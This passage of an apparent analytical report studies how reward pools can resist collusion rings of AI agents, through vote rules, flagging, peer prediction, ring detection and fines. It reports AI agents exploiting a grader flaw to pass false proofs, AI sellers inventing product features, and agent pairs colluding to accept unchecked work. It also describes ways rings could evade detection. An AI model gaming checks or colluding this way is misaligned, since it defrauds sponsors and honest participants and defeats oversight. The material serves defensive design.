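The rule works better with assigned voters. Suppose four randomly chosen agents with equal weight score each piece, and the rule caps every score at the highest level that at least two of them support. A single ally can raise the piece no higher than the best honest score. The ring needs two allies among the four to raise it further. For a ring of ten among 100 agents, the chance of drawing at least one ally is 32%, but the chance of drawing at least two is only 4%. If one operator controls half of the eligible accounts, however, two or more of the four voters will usually be its own.

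Honest voters lose the most under this rule when they have unusual taste or early information. Bittensor acknowledges that a validator exploring promising new miners can look like one that is inflating scores, so it lets subnets soften the penalty. If copies of one model hold most of the votes, their shared taste becomes the consensus, and the rule clips higher scores from other voters even though nobody has colluded.

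### Making repeated votes count for less

Steem's voting rules did nothing to limit rings. Monteoliva Mosteiro mentions a community proposal to reduce the influence of users who repeatedly vote for the same account. In a simple version for the weekly vote, an agent's first vote for an author in each ten-week season would count as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3, and so on.

Two agents that vote for each other every week then give each other

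1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.93 votes

over the season, instead of ten. The discount targets lasting pairs, the most profitable kind of ring per member in the weekly vote. It also needs no information about who owns each account.

A larger ring can avoid a penalty on repeated votes by rotating them. In a ring of 11, each member can vote for a different partner every week and never repeat a vote during the season. Separate agents would have to agree on a schedule, but a single operator running the whole ring could set one with a few lines of code. The operator could also publish from a new account whenever the old one became expensive to support.

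On Steem, an operator could have avoided the discount cheaply by splitting its stake among enough accounts. Each account could cast about 70 full-strength votes a week, so the operator would have needed 71 accounts to avoid both self-votes and repeats within a week. In 2018 an account cost 0.1 STEEM to create, so all 71 would have cost 7.1 STEEM. The operator would also have needed to lock up the minimum stake Steem required for posting, but it could have used those tokens to vote.

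The discount hurts loyal readers and the authors they follow. By the tenth week, an author with seven regular supporters receives the equivalent of 0.7 votes, less than an author with one new supporter. The sponsor may accept this if the pool exists to help people discover new authors, but if it exists to pay for dependable work, the rule penalises the authors it should reward. A slower discount or a shorter season would help these authors, but it would also help lasting pairs.

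Repeat discounts also miss agents that always vote alike for a changing list of outsiders. To cover this case, a participant in the thread on *Pairwise coordination subsidies* suggested giving two voters less influence the more their past votes agreed, arguing that a predictable vote adds little information.

### How much to discount honest copies

The information argument applies to copies of one model even when they are honest. Ten copies that misjudge work in the same way tell the sponsor less than ten independent judges. If every judge is equally accurate and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* judgements is as reliable as the average of

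*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten copies count as about 1.8 judges. With ρ = 0, they count as ten, and with ρ = 1, they count as one.

A sponsor can estimate ρ before launch by having several copies score the same pieces, with the authors' names hidden, and comparing the scores with a careful check of each piece's quality. The estimate has to use the copies' errors rather than their raw scores, because honest judges should agree about work that is plainly good or bad. Buterin's overlap measure doesn't separate shared errors from justified agreement, so it also discounts two donors who independently found the best projects.

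Applying the estimate is harder, because the sponsor has to know which agents run the same model. If the discount depends on what owners declare, a ring can claim to run ten different models, while owners who tell the truth lose influence. The sponsor could instead run the voting agents itself and record which model each one uses. It could then count copies correctly, but it would lose the openness it wanted when it let participants bring their own agents.

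## Giving agents the power to flag and downvote

A payout discount reduces the influence of everyone who votes alike, including honest voters. Flags are more selective, because an agent that sees an undeserved reward can cancel only that reward. But ring members can flag too, and they often gain more from flagging than honest agents do.

### Why honest agents flag too little

In the weekly vote with a ring of ten, a ring member's post gets 1.9 votes on average and earns 19 units, while an outsider's gets 0.9 votes and earns 9. Suppose one flag cancels a post's whole reward. Flagging a ring member's post then returns its 19 units to the other 99 agents, an average of about 0.2 units each. Because the rule pays in proportion to votes, an outsider gains about 0.17 units, while each of the flagged agent's nine partners gains 0.37.

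If flagging uses up an agent's only vote, the agent loses far more than it gains. Another agent might have paid up to 10 units for that vote. Even an agent that never trades votes would give up 4 units if the sponsor paid that much for a vote for a good post. The 90 outsiders together gain 15.7 units from the flag, so flagging is worthwhile for the group but not for any one agent in it. Economists call this a free-rider problem. It gets worse as the pool grows, since 19 units divided among 10,000 agents is about 0.002 each.

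A flag that broke up the ring for good would be worth more. If all ten members went back to honest voting, each outsider would earn an extra unit a week, or 10 units over ten weeks. But breaking up a ring would probably take many flags, and an outsider gains just as much if others cast them.

If agents lose nothing by flagging, a selfish agent will flag the posts with the most votes. Suppose one outsider's excellent post has seven votes. Cancelling it brings an average outsider about 0.7 units, four times as much as cancelling a ring post. The ring, which holds 19 votes, gains about 14 units from the same flag. The benefit is proportional to the flagger's share of the votes, so rings and popular authors have the strongest reason to flag. Ring members in Li and colleagues' simulated conferences marked down outsiders because of a similar incentive.

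### How flags become weapons

The target of a flag can retaliate. An outsider that flags a ring post gains 0.17 units but risks losing its own reward of 9, so even a free flag isn't worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above about 2%. The sponsor can hide flaggers' names, but then other participants can't check whether someone flags only rivals.

Stake weighting gives large holders more power. If flags carry the same weight as votes, an agent with 101 of the pool's 200 locked tokens can cancel any other author's reward, even if everyone else votes for the post.

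Small accounts can also remove posts by acting together. Hired moderators are expensive, as *A Collusion-Resistant Automation Scheme for Social Moderation Systems* points out, so a platform may hide posts automatically after, say, five reports. A ring of ten agents can then remove any post, and so can one operator with five accounts. A higher threshold would stop them, but it would also leave up spam that few honest agents see.

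People do not always abuse flags. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) studied a site where human inspectors checked each report, usually within a day, and nobody faced a penalty for a false one. Users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld, and the researchers concluded from this high correlation that most reports were valid. A reward pool is a harder case, because a successful flag there moves money from the target to its competitors.

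### Free flags, bounties, moderators and deposits

A sponsor can give each agent a separate allowance of flags, as Steem did with its free downvotes in 2019. Agents then no longer have to give up a vote to flag, but flagging still takes effort and exposes them to retaliation. Ring accounts get the allowance too, so an operator with 100 accounts has 100 times as many flags as an honest agent with one.

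A bounty for each correct flag compensates agents for the effort of flagging, but an operator could publish spam from one account and flag it from another to collect the bounty. The sponsor can deter this by paying the bounty out of the reward that the flag cancels. If the bounty is 5 units, a ring that flags its own post, which would have earned 19 units, loses 14. A ring that expects to be caught anyway could still flag itself first to recover the 5 units.

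Another option is to appoint moderators that have no share in the pool and so gain nothing by flagging good authors. Human moderators may have too little time. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) quotes the technology news site Slashdot, which found that 25 trusted people could not keep up with thousands of posts a day. Moderation bots can keep up, but participants may test drafts against a similar model until one passes. On Steem, such bots borrowed their voting power from users, so a large lender could withdraw that power if a bot flagged the lender's friends.

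*Social Turing Tests* (2012) proposed crowdsourcing the search for Sybil accounts, on the grounds that careful people could spot small inconsistencies in fake profiles. This probably works less well against agents, since a language model can write consistent profiles and even the honest accounts are not human.

A deposit discourages careless and malicious flags. Let *B* be the bounty, *D* the deposit that the flagger loses if the sponsor overturns the flag, *c* the cost of examining a post, and *p* the chance that the flag stands. Flagging is worthwhile if

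*pB* − (1 − *p*)*D* ≥ *c*, which holds when *p* ≥ (*c* + *D*) / (*B* + *D*).

With a bounty of 5 and a cost of 1, an agent will flag when it is at least 20% sure of success if there is no deposit, 60% sure if the deposit is 5, and 84% sure if it is 20. A deposit of 20 would therefore stop an honest agent that is 80% sure from flagging.

The required deposit depends on how often the sponsor catches false flags. A ring that eliminates the post with seven votes gains about 14 units plus the bounty of 5. If the sponsor overturns half of all false flags, the deposit has to exceed 19 units to make the attack unprofitable. If it overturns four in five, about 5 units is enough. Average agents earn only 10 units a week, so the 19-unit deposit is a serious risk for them but a minor one for a wealthy holder. If ring members can vote on appeals, they can also overturn correct flags and make honest flaggers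 lose their deposits.

Both bounties and deposits require someone to decide which flags were right. A sponsor can let any agent raise a flag but have four randomly chosen jurors decide whether it was right. If 10 of 100 agents form a ring and the flagged agent is outside it, ring members will make up three or more of the four jurors about 0.3% of the time. The jurors also need a reason to examine the post and report honestly, even though the sponsor may never learn whether the flag was right.

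### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction pays a reporter according to how its report compares with those of others who saw the same thing. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2014) use the example of customers reviewing a plumber. They assume that 80% of plumbers are good and satisfy a customer 90% of the time, while the rest satisfy a customer 15% of the time.

The review site compares each report with one from another customer. It pays $2.62 if both are negative, $1.54 if both are positive, and nothing if they differ. A satisfied customer has learned that the plumber is probably good, so there is an 87% chance that the other customer was also satisfied. An honest report then earns 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 on average, and a false complaint earns 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34. For a dissatisfied customer, there is a 61% chance that the other was dissatisfied too, so an honest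 complaint earns $1.60 on average and false praise earns $0.60. In both cases honesty pays a dollar more if the other customer is honest.

The same payments reward people who agree to lie. Honest customers earn about $1.40 on average, but if everyone complains regardless of the work, they each earn $2.62. In a reward pool, where a complaint is a vote to uphold a flag, jurors would earn the most by upholding every flag. Jurca and Faltings report that in every scheme of this kind that compares a yes-or-no report with just one other, some false pattern of reports pays more than honesty. Comparing each report with several others doesn't automatically help. They prove that the cheapest way to make honesty worthwhile is to pay only for unanimous agreement, which colluders can arrange.

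### Paying when all but one agree

Jurca and Faltings's solution relies on the fact that even good plumbers sometimes disappoint. Honest reports therefore often include one dissenter, while colluders who all give the same report never produce one. The scheme compares each report with at least three others and pays well only if all but one of the others agree with it. For the plumber example with four customers, their formula gives these payments, where ε is a very small amount:

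| Positive reports among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a negative report | 0 | $12.37 | 0 | ε |
| Payment for a positive report | ε | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

If everyone complains, nobody earns anything, and a customer who switches to praise earns ε. Honest customers earn about $1.82 each on average. If all four customers can coordinate only by following the same rule, honesty is the only stable outcome. The sponsor can pay less if it accepts that false agreement may also be stable, as long as customers earn less from false agreement than from honesty.

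The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- At least four agents must report on the same thing.
- The sponsor and the reporters must agree in advance on how common good work is and how often good and bad work draws complaints.
- Colluders must settle on their plan before they see the work. If they can compare notes afterwards, each one knows what the others will report, and no payment scheme can make it strictly prefer the truth in every case.
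- They must be unable to share their earnings. If all four can, they can arrange for three to complain and one to praise, and split about $37, compared with about $7 for honest reporting.

AI agents can easily break the last two conditions. They can exchange messages within seconds of reading a post, and one operator may own several of them. Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes without exchanging messages. The calculation, however, assumes that customers' experiences with a plumber of a given quality are independent of each other.

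Jurca and Faltings also claim that, under a variant that pays ε for unanimous agreement, one honest reporter among the four is enough to make honesty the only stable outcome even if the other three collude, but the three can sustain a dishonest outcome by always complaining. When the honest customer praises the work, exactly three of the four reports agree, and each colluder earns $12.37. The honest customer is satisfied 75% of the time, so each colluder averages about $9.28. A colluder that switches to praise earns nothing, so none has a reason to leave.

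Two colluders with separate owners can't keep up false complaints, because one that sees good work earns more by reporting it. An operator that owns both accounts still gains from lying, since it earns about $4.83 by always complaining and $3.64 by being honest. If jurors were chosen at random, at least two members of a ring of ten would sit on an outsider's jury about 5% of the time, so the sponsor needs both random juries and a limit on duplicate accounts.

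### Rating the raters

Instead of paying for honesty, a sponsor can estimate how reliable each rater is. Ghosh and colleagues assume that every post is either acceptable or abusive and that each rater judges correctly with some fixed but unknown probability. The sponsor needs to know just one rater who is right more than half the time. In the simplest version, in which everyone rates every post, the method works like this:

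1. For each pair of posts, count the raters who gave both posts the same verdict and subtract those who gave them different verdicts.
2. Split the posts into two groups that best fit these counts. The mathematical tool is the leading eigenvector of the table of counts, which gives each post a positive or negative sign.
3. Label one group acceptable and the other abusive, choosing the labels that agree better with the known rater.
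4. Estimate every rater's accuracy from how often it agrees with those labels.

For later posts, the sponsor adds up the verdicts, giving a rater with accuracy ψ the weight

½ ln(ψ / (1 − ψ)).

A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.20, so the first outweighs five of the second. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −1.10, so the method reverses its verdicts, which makes even raters who lie every time useful to the sponsor.

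Colluders do more damage when they choose their verdicts together. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the method tolerates a small fraction of them, but the proven limit is very small. With *b* colluders and *g* honest raters, collusion adds at most

6*b* / (*κg*)

to the share of posts that the method gets wrong, where *κ* is the average of (2ψ − 1)² among the honest raters. If they are right 80% of the time, *κ* is 0.36. To keep the extra errors below 10%, there can be no more than six colluders per 1,000 honest raters. For ten colluders and 90 honest raters, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Ghosh and colleagues point out that their bounds are pessimistic and that the method did well in simulations with far fewer ratings than the proofs require.

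A ring can also build trust by judging accurately, then lie about the one post it cares about. Ten ring members with 90% accuracy have a combined weight of 11. If all 90 honest agents rate the post with 80% accuracy, their net weight on the correct side averages 37, and the ring loses. If only 20 of them rate it, their net weight averages about 8, and the ring usually wins. A sponsor that weights ratings by earned trust therefore needs many ratings on each disputed post, or must choose the raters itself.

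The method gives no one a reason to rate carefully, a problem Ghosh and colleagues say they leave aside. It also works only where posts have a correct label. Abusive posts usually do, but an average post with two bought votes does not look abusive. Flaggers who see only the post can identify spam and plagiarism, but they need the voting record to recognise a ring.

### When DeepMind's agents reported each other

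The calculation predicts that selfish agents will rarely report others when doing so hurts them. In a Google DeepMind experiment, many agents reported cheating without being asked. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* gives the title of the paper on the experiment as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* and its date as 3 September 2026.

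The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each agent had its own mathematical persona and an isolated workspace. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, adds that the researchers asked the agents to behave like scientists at a shared conference. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages, and file complaints through a feedback system. A shared library automatically published every proof that the grader accepted.

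The first agent to submit a passing solution to a problem got permanent credit for it, so the agents competed for a fixed stock of rewards. The instructions forbade cheating and threatened offenders with zero credit, but only the automatic grader enforced these rules.

The agents solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. One agent then found a flaw in the grader, and others learned how to exploit it from the library. Within half an hour, they had used it to pass the remaining 34. The Next Web reports that nine agents used the flaw without hesitation and five more did so after first refusing. Another 24 opposed it, and 62 never noticed.

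The opponents checked suspicious proofs, warned other agents, filed bug reports, announced boycotts, and demanded that the organisers take away the cheats' credit and reopen the problems. Nobody read the complaints until after the run. Pplware's *IA da Google aprendeu a fazer batota ao resolver problemas matemáticos* explains that the agents had no power to moderate, so they could not remove a false proof or cancel the credit for it. One agent that changed sides had concluded from its peers' success that the threat of punishment was a bluff.

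Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated. This is encouraging for a sponsor who worries that agents won't flag enough, since the reports earned no reward and some agents gave up further submissions to protest. But the objectors also stood to gain from stopping the cheats, who were taking problems the objectors might have solved. The cheating was also unusually easy to identify, because any agent could inspect a fake proof, whereas a vote between ring members looks like any other vote. All the agents ran the same model, and one guessed that the problems were a test. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the published counts don't show how much the ratio of cheats to objectors varied.

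DeepMind's researchers recommend penalties that increase with repeated offences, rules that agents help to make, and monitored communication channels, according to The Indian Express. The experiment did not test these measures. If the agents had been able to cancel credit themselves, the 14 cheats could have used that power against the 24 objectors.

### Acting on a flag before the payout

Vaid suggests that the DeepMind agents' warnings also failed because they came after the grader had accepted the cheats. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record carried no label, far fewer than when it showed the cheat as accepted.

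A second warning reduced cheating further. When an unlabelled record of six teammates contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents copied it without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after two. The warning's placement also mattered. A message in the team chat worked, but a note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the shared record had little effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 without it.

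Reversing an acceptance was less effective than warning early. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A sponsor should therefore hold each reward for a fixed period and let jurors rule on any flags before the sponsor pays or marks the work as accepted. During that period, a flag should only trigger a review. If a flag froze the payment until somebody cleared the post, a ring could keep honest authors waiting by filing a new flag each time a jury rejected the last one.

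## Finding rings and penalising them

The sponsor can look for rings by searching the voting record for groups whose members favour one another. It then has to decide how sure it must be before it takes money from anyone.

### Four checks on the voting record

To find rings, the sponsor first draws a graph with a dot for each agent and an arrow from agent A to agent B for each vote A casts for B. In the weekly vote, 100 agents produce 1,000 arrows over a ten-week season.

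The next step is to measure how often agents return votes and how densely the arrows connect the agents within each group, and to compare both with chance. If everyone voted at random for a season, about 46 of the 4,950 possible pairs would exchange at least one vote in each direction, so a single exchange is weak evidence of a ring. A pair with at least two votes each way would appear in about one season in eleven. Ten agents voting at random would give about nine of their 100 votes to one another, while a ring of ten can give all 100.

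Good authors attract more votes, so a fairer baseline than random voting is to shuffle the real votes many times while keeping the number that each agent cast and received. There are also about 17 trillion ways to choose ten agents from 100, and some of those groups will look close-knit by luck. To allow for this, the sponsor should run the same search on every shuffled record and suspect a group only if it is denser than nearly all the groups found in those searches.

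Members of a ring can try to hide by sending half of their votes to outsiders. They would still give each other 50 votes instead of the nine expected by chance, and they would earn only half as much from the ring.

The third check is whether accounts vote at nearly the same time. If two accounts each vote once a week at unrelated times, their votes will fall within a minute of each other about once in 5,000 weeks. But many agents run on a schedule, which is enough to make their votes bunch together, so the sponsor should compare a suspicious pair with other agents on the same schedule. The regularity that Li measured on Moltbook concerns a single account's habits, not who cooperates with whom.

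Finally, the sponsor checks whether the votes fit the quality of the work. It can mix the group's posts with others and send them to judges who see neither names nor votes. It can also compare how often insiders and outsiders vote for the same author. In the ring of ten, each of a member's nine partners votes for that member about 11% of the time, and each outsider does so 1% of the time. An author who attracts votes only through good work should get them at similar rates from both groups.

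### FRAUDAR and its successors

Software has to do the searching in a large pool. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) describes unusually dense, synchronised groups as the main signal that many fraud detectors look for. One of the best known is FRAUDAR, which Hooi and co-authors published in 2016. Applied to votes, it works like this:

1. Put the voters on one side of a graph and the posts on the other, with a line for each vote.
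2. Give each line a weight, and make it smaller if the post is popular, since many honest accounts vote for popular posts. The sponsor can also give an account or post a suspicion score of its own.
3. Score any group of accounts and posts by adding up the weights and suspicion scores inside it and dividing by the number of accounts and posts.
4. Start with the whole graph. Remove the account or post that contributes least, recalculate the score, and repeat until nothing is left.
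5. Report the group that had the highest score along the way.

Suppose 1,000 honest accounts cast two votes each across 1,000 posts, and 20 ring accounts all vote for the same ten of them. With every weight set to 1 and no suspicion scores, the whole graph has 2,200 votes among 2,020 accounts and posts, a score of 1.09. The ring and its posts have 200 votes among 30, a score of 6.7. The honest accounts and the other posts have few votes each, so the method removes them first, leaving the ring and its posts.

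Ring accounts may try to look normal by also voting for honest posts, a tactic known as camouflage. If each account adds ten votes scattered across the site, the ring's score stays at 6.7, because the score counts only votes inside the group. If the accounts all add votes for the same popular posts, those posts could join the suspicious group, but the smaller weight on popular posts guards against this. Rings can also trick honest users into voting for their posts.

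A ring is harder to detect when its accounts coordinate less tightly. An operator with 200 accounts can have each account vote once, so that each of the ten posts still gets 20 votes. The ring's score is then 0.95, slightly below the score of the whole graph. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) identifies this as a weakness of FRAUDAR and cites a campaign on the Chinese network Weibo in which three million fake accounts followed 20 others.

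Later methods changed the graph, the score or the speed. *No Place to Hide* (2018) applies a score of the same form to a graph that links accounts by shared information, and looks for several groups at once. *Dupin* (2025), developed with the delivery and payments company Grab, is designed to find fraudulent groups in seconds in graphs with billions of links.

FRAUDAR's score is a poor fit for the weekly vote because everyone casts the same number of votes. Over the season, a ring that keeps every vote to itself has ten votes per agent, and so does the whole pool. TellTail, a method from 2020, avoids this problem by subtracting the number of links expected by chance. The ring of ten has about 91 more votes than expected, while the whole pool has no excess.

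### Detecting rings from reviewers' bids

Dense-group methods did badly in the most careful test on peer review. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, used one set of bids from a real AI conference with 596 reviewers and a partly synthetic set with 2,483. They drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on any of the second's papers, and defined a group's density as the share of possible arrows within it that were present.

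The researchers first counted honest groups, because a ring that is no larger or denser than an honest group cannot stand out. They found many such groups, since people in the same research community bid on each other's work even when they aren't colluding. They then planted rings of various sizes and densities and ran several detectors, including FRAUDAR and TellTail.

They scored each detector by overlap, which is the number of reviewers in both the true ring and the flagged group, divided by the number in either. The best average score of any detector across the two data sets was about 31%, even when all ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers. A detector would get that score if it flagged ten reviewers and just under five of them belonged to a ten-member ring. No honest group of ten in the real conference data was as dense as the ring, yet the detectors still failed to pick it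 out. TellTail did find larger rings reliably.

Rings that escaped every detector could still benefit their members. In the real data, up to 30% of the ring's papers went to an ally for review, and up to 54% of colluders had at least one paper reviewed by an ally. In the other dataset, the figures were 24% and 35%.

These results come from planted rings. Jecmen and colleagues assumed that the original bids were honest and gave the detectors only bids and authorship. Tests on individual reviewers did no better in the simulated conferences of Zhou and colleagues. One test assumes that a cheat will reject most papers and bid positively only on a few targets. The simulated colluders kept their normal bids and added the targets, so the test rated them less suspicious than when they were honest.

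### Removing a group's votes

A sponsor can instead ask what a group's votes did. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, delete all the reviews that a suspected group wrote and recalculate the results. They look for three signs:

- Fewer of the group's own papers win acceptance once its reviews are gone.
- Outsiders' average scores rise.
- Reviewers disagreed unusually about the group's papers, as they would if allies praised them and strangers did not.

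Each test repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size to show whether the suspects' effect is large. It flags the suspects only if at most one random group shows an equal or larger effect, which keeps the false alarm rate below 1% for each test. A sponsor that acts on any of the three tests could therefore have a false alarm rate of up to 3%.

In the weekly vote, deleting the votes of a ring of ten agents cuts the ring's earnings from 190 units to 100, while deleting the votes of ten honest agents barely changes their earnings.

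Rabinovitz and colleagues planted rings in data on 2,594 papers from ICLR 2021 and made colluders two and a half times as likely as chance to review an ally. The three tests combined detected nearly all rings of about 20 members or more. But the most sensitive test measures harm to outsiders, so it misses a ring that only promotes its own members. The test for promotion detected only rings of about 50 members or more. Rings of either size are far larger than the pairs that profit most in the weekly vote.

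These error rates also apply only when someone has already named a suspect group. To find candidates, Rabinovitz and colleagues sort reviewers into clusters by research keywords and institution, which gives 79 clusters in the ICLR data, and then discard members who seem innocent. Testing 79 honest clusters at a 1% false-alarm rate each would raise at least one false alarm more than half the time, so the search has to control errors across all its tests, and they report that it does. The search also relies on colluders having similar backgrounds, but strangers who meet through a public advertisement may not have them, and an agent can rewrite its profile.

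### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the agents it flags if rings are rare. Suppose a platform has 10,000 agents and 1% of them belong to rings. The detector catches 90% of ring members and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else:

- It flags 90 of the 100 ring members.
- It flags 198 of the 9,900 honest agents.
- Of the 288 agents it flags, 90 are guilty, or about 31%.

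If 10% of agents were in rings, 83% of the agents flagged by the same detector would be ring members. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help even more. If 1% of agents were still in rings but the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the detector would flag about ten honest agents, and 90% of its flags would be correct.

A second check on the flagged agents can achieve much the same. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it flags 81 ring members and about four honest agents again, so 95% of the agents flagged twice belong to rings. A blind assessment of quality is a better second check than another density score, which would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

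False alarms accumulate when screening is repeated. An honest agent with a 2% chance of a false flag each week has a 65% chance of at least one within a year. A sponsor that bans agents after a single flag would eventually lose most of its honest participants.

### When copies look like a ring

Copies of the same model are the most likely false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents run one model that is biased towards its own style. If each copy is three times as likely to choose another copy's post as any other agent's, the copies give each other about 83 of their 200 votes in a season, compared with 38 by chance. If they also wake at the same time and vote within seconds of one another, three of the four checks point to a ring even though no agent has made a deal.

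Idowu and colleagues write that the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents is distinguishing coordination from correlation. A second check based on voting patterns would also not be independent of the first, because it would flag the same copies.

A better baseline is how other copies of the same model vote. If five copies give most of their votes to each other and few to the other 15, a shared taste for the model's style does not explain it. The sponsor can also hide authors' names for a few weeks. Voting based on style should continue, but voting arranged between particular accounts should decline unless members find another way to recognise each other's posts. If the copies only share a taste, the sponsor can discount their votes without fining anyone.

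### How large a fine has to be

Once the sponsor has confirmed a ring, the fine must outweigh what the members expected to gain. Let *g* be a member's weekly gain, *p* the chance that the sponsor catches it in a given week, and *F* the fine. Membership doesn't pay if

*pF* > *g*, which means *F* > *g* / *p*.

A member of the ring of ten gains 9 units a week. If the sponsor has a 5% chance of catching it each week, it lasts 20 weeks on average and gains 20 × 9 = 180 units, so the fine has to exceed 180 units. Confiscating only the last week's gain would leave it about 171 units ahead.

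If honest agents are sometimes fined too, each with a weekly chance *q*, the fine has to exceed *g* / (*p* − *q*), because an agent compares the gain with the extra risk of a fine that membership brings. If *q* is 2%, the fine rises to 300 units, and an honest agent loses an average of 6 of its 10 units a week to wrongful fines. Careful review of each case helps the pool more than a harsher fine. If review cuts *q* to 0.1%, a fine of about 184 units is enough, and honest agents lose about 0.2 units a week.

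A fine of 180 units is also 18 weeks' income for an average agent, and an agent with an empty account cannot pay it. The sponsor could ask for a deposit, which would keep out many newcomers, or hold back recent payouts and confiscate them if it finds a ring. Ten weeks of a ring member's payouts come to 190 units, enough to cover the fine, but a new member has no payouts to confiscate at first.

Detecting rings may achieve little without an adequate penalty. In one set of simulations by Li and colleagues, agents chose their own allies, and the conference had a 30% chance of catching any pair that boosted each other twice within five rounds. It caught about 324 pairs per run, but when nothing limited the number of allies, the accepted papers still lost 35% of their value.

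Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for cases where the sponsor has only a noisy signal. Their simulated marketplace hosted AI sellers that invented product features, and the platform saw customers' complaints but never learned which claims were true. A penalty on every complaint hurt honest sellers, who also received some by mistake. Their rule is

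penalty = *c* × (1 + λ*r*) × (complaint rate − τ), or zero if the complaint rate is below τ,

where *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, *c* sets the overall severity, and τ is the level of complaints that the platform forgives. They set τ at about 7.5%, just above the rate for honest sellers, and λ at about 3.6, so a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per excess complaint as one with none. The reason is that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less.

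A pool could likewise forgive the amount of vote returning that is normal among honest agents and penalise only the excess. Yang and colleagues report that their rule left honest sellers unharmed. However, the rule needs a large honest group to estimate the normal level, and they assumed the rate at which scrutiny falls. They also found that the penalty changed sellers' behaviour through an added note, which appeared after an agent's reputation dropped and prompted it to reconsider its actions.

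### Coming back under a new name

An agent loses little by being excluded if it can register again. In the weekly vote, a new account earns as much as an old one, so a banned ring member loses perhaps a week's earnings.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, analyse this problem for agents that sell services. In their model, an agent has a reputation score and a track record of some length, and both bring it business. Each period it can work honestly for a fee, or cheat once, keep part of the money entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Let θ be the share it can take, *f* its fee as a share of the business, *R* the cost of returning and *v* the value of the business. The platform holds a deposit equal to a share *s* of that value, which the agent forfeits if it cheats. Leaving aside the cost of good work and of tying up the deposit, cheating pays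 immediately if

(θ − *s*)*v* − *R* > *fv*.

Suppose an agent can take half of the money, charges a 10% fee and can return for free. The deposit must then be at least 40% of the business to remove the immediate gain from taking the money. If returning costs 10% of the business, a 30% deposit is enough. An agent that also values its future income might stay honest with a smaller deposit, depending on how much it would lose by starting again.

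A good reputation doesn't always make an agent safer. It gives the agent more future income to lose but also more money to steal, and Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the temptation to steal grows with reputation. Something similar could happen in a reward pool that gives trusted voters more weight, because their votes would fetch a higher price.

They also compare giving a cheat a bad rating under its existing name with making it start again under a new one. A bad rating leaves the rest of a long record intact, so losing the name is the harsher penalty if the old record is still worth more than a fresh start. Neither penalty deters much if an agent can rebuild its record quickly.

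In the weekly vote, the sponsor could put new accounts on unpaid probation, so that an agent that loses its name also loses income. A ring member earns 19 units a week for an average of 20 weeks, then nothing during probation. Its long-run average falls below an honest agent's 10 units a week only if probation lasts more than 18 weeks. An honest newcomer would lose 180 units over those 18 weeks. An operator can also prepare spare accounts so that one has always finished its probation.

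The penalty therefore has to apply to something the operator cannot replace for free, such as a deposit or a verified legal identity. Gatta and colleagues point out that the ERC-8004 registries give an agent a lasting name without tying it to anyone economically accountable. Idowu and colleagues note that there is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as the same agent, so a technical fingerprint is not enough either.

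### What stopped collusion once it had formed

The calculation of fines assumes that agents stop colluding when it no longer benefits them. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono tested this assumption with the game in which two agents check each other's work and break a rule by accepting it without the full log. He saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted unchecked work in two episodes. He then continued each history from that point several times, changing one thing each time. He used 15 histories from each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unchecked work.

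| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Fine with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
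| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward changed little, even when the agents received a notice that it had stopped. The reward was necessary to start the behaviour but not to keep it going.

The fine deducted 10 points for every acceptance without the full log, the same number that a correct verdict earned. Accepting could no longer earn more than rejecting, yet the unexplained fine had no significant effect. A message that named the violation worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, whose collusion fell in all 15 histories. DeepSeek's collusion fell only slightly, and Gemini's drop could have been due to chance. A fine of more than 180 units may therefore fail if agents don't connect it with what they did, so the sponsor should at least tell them what it is for.

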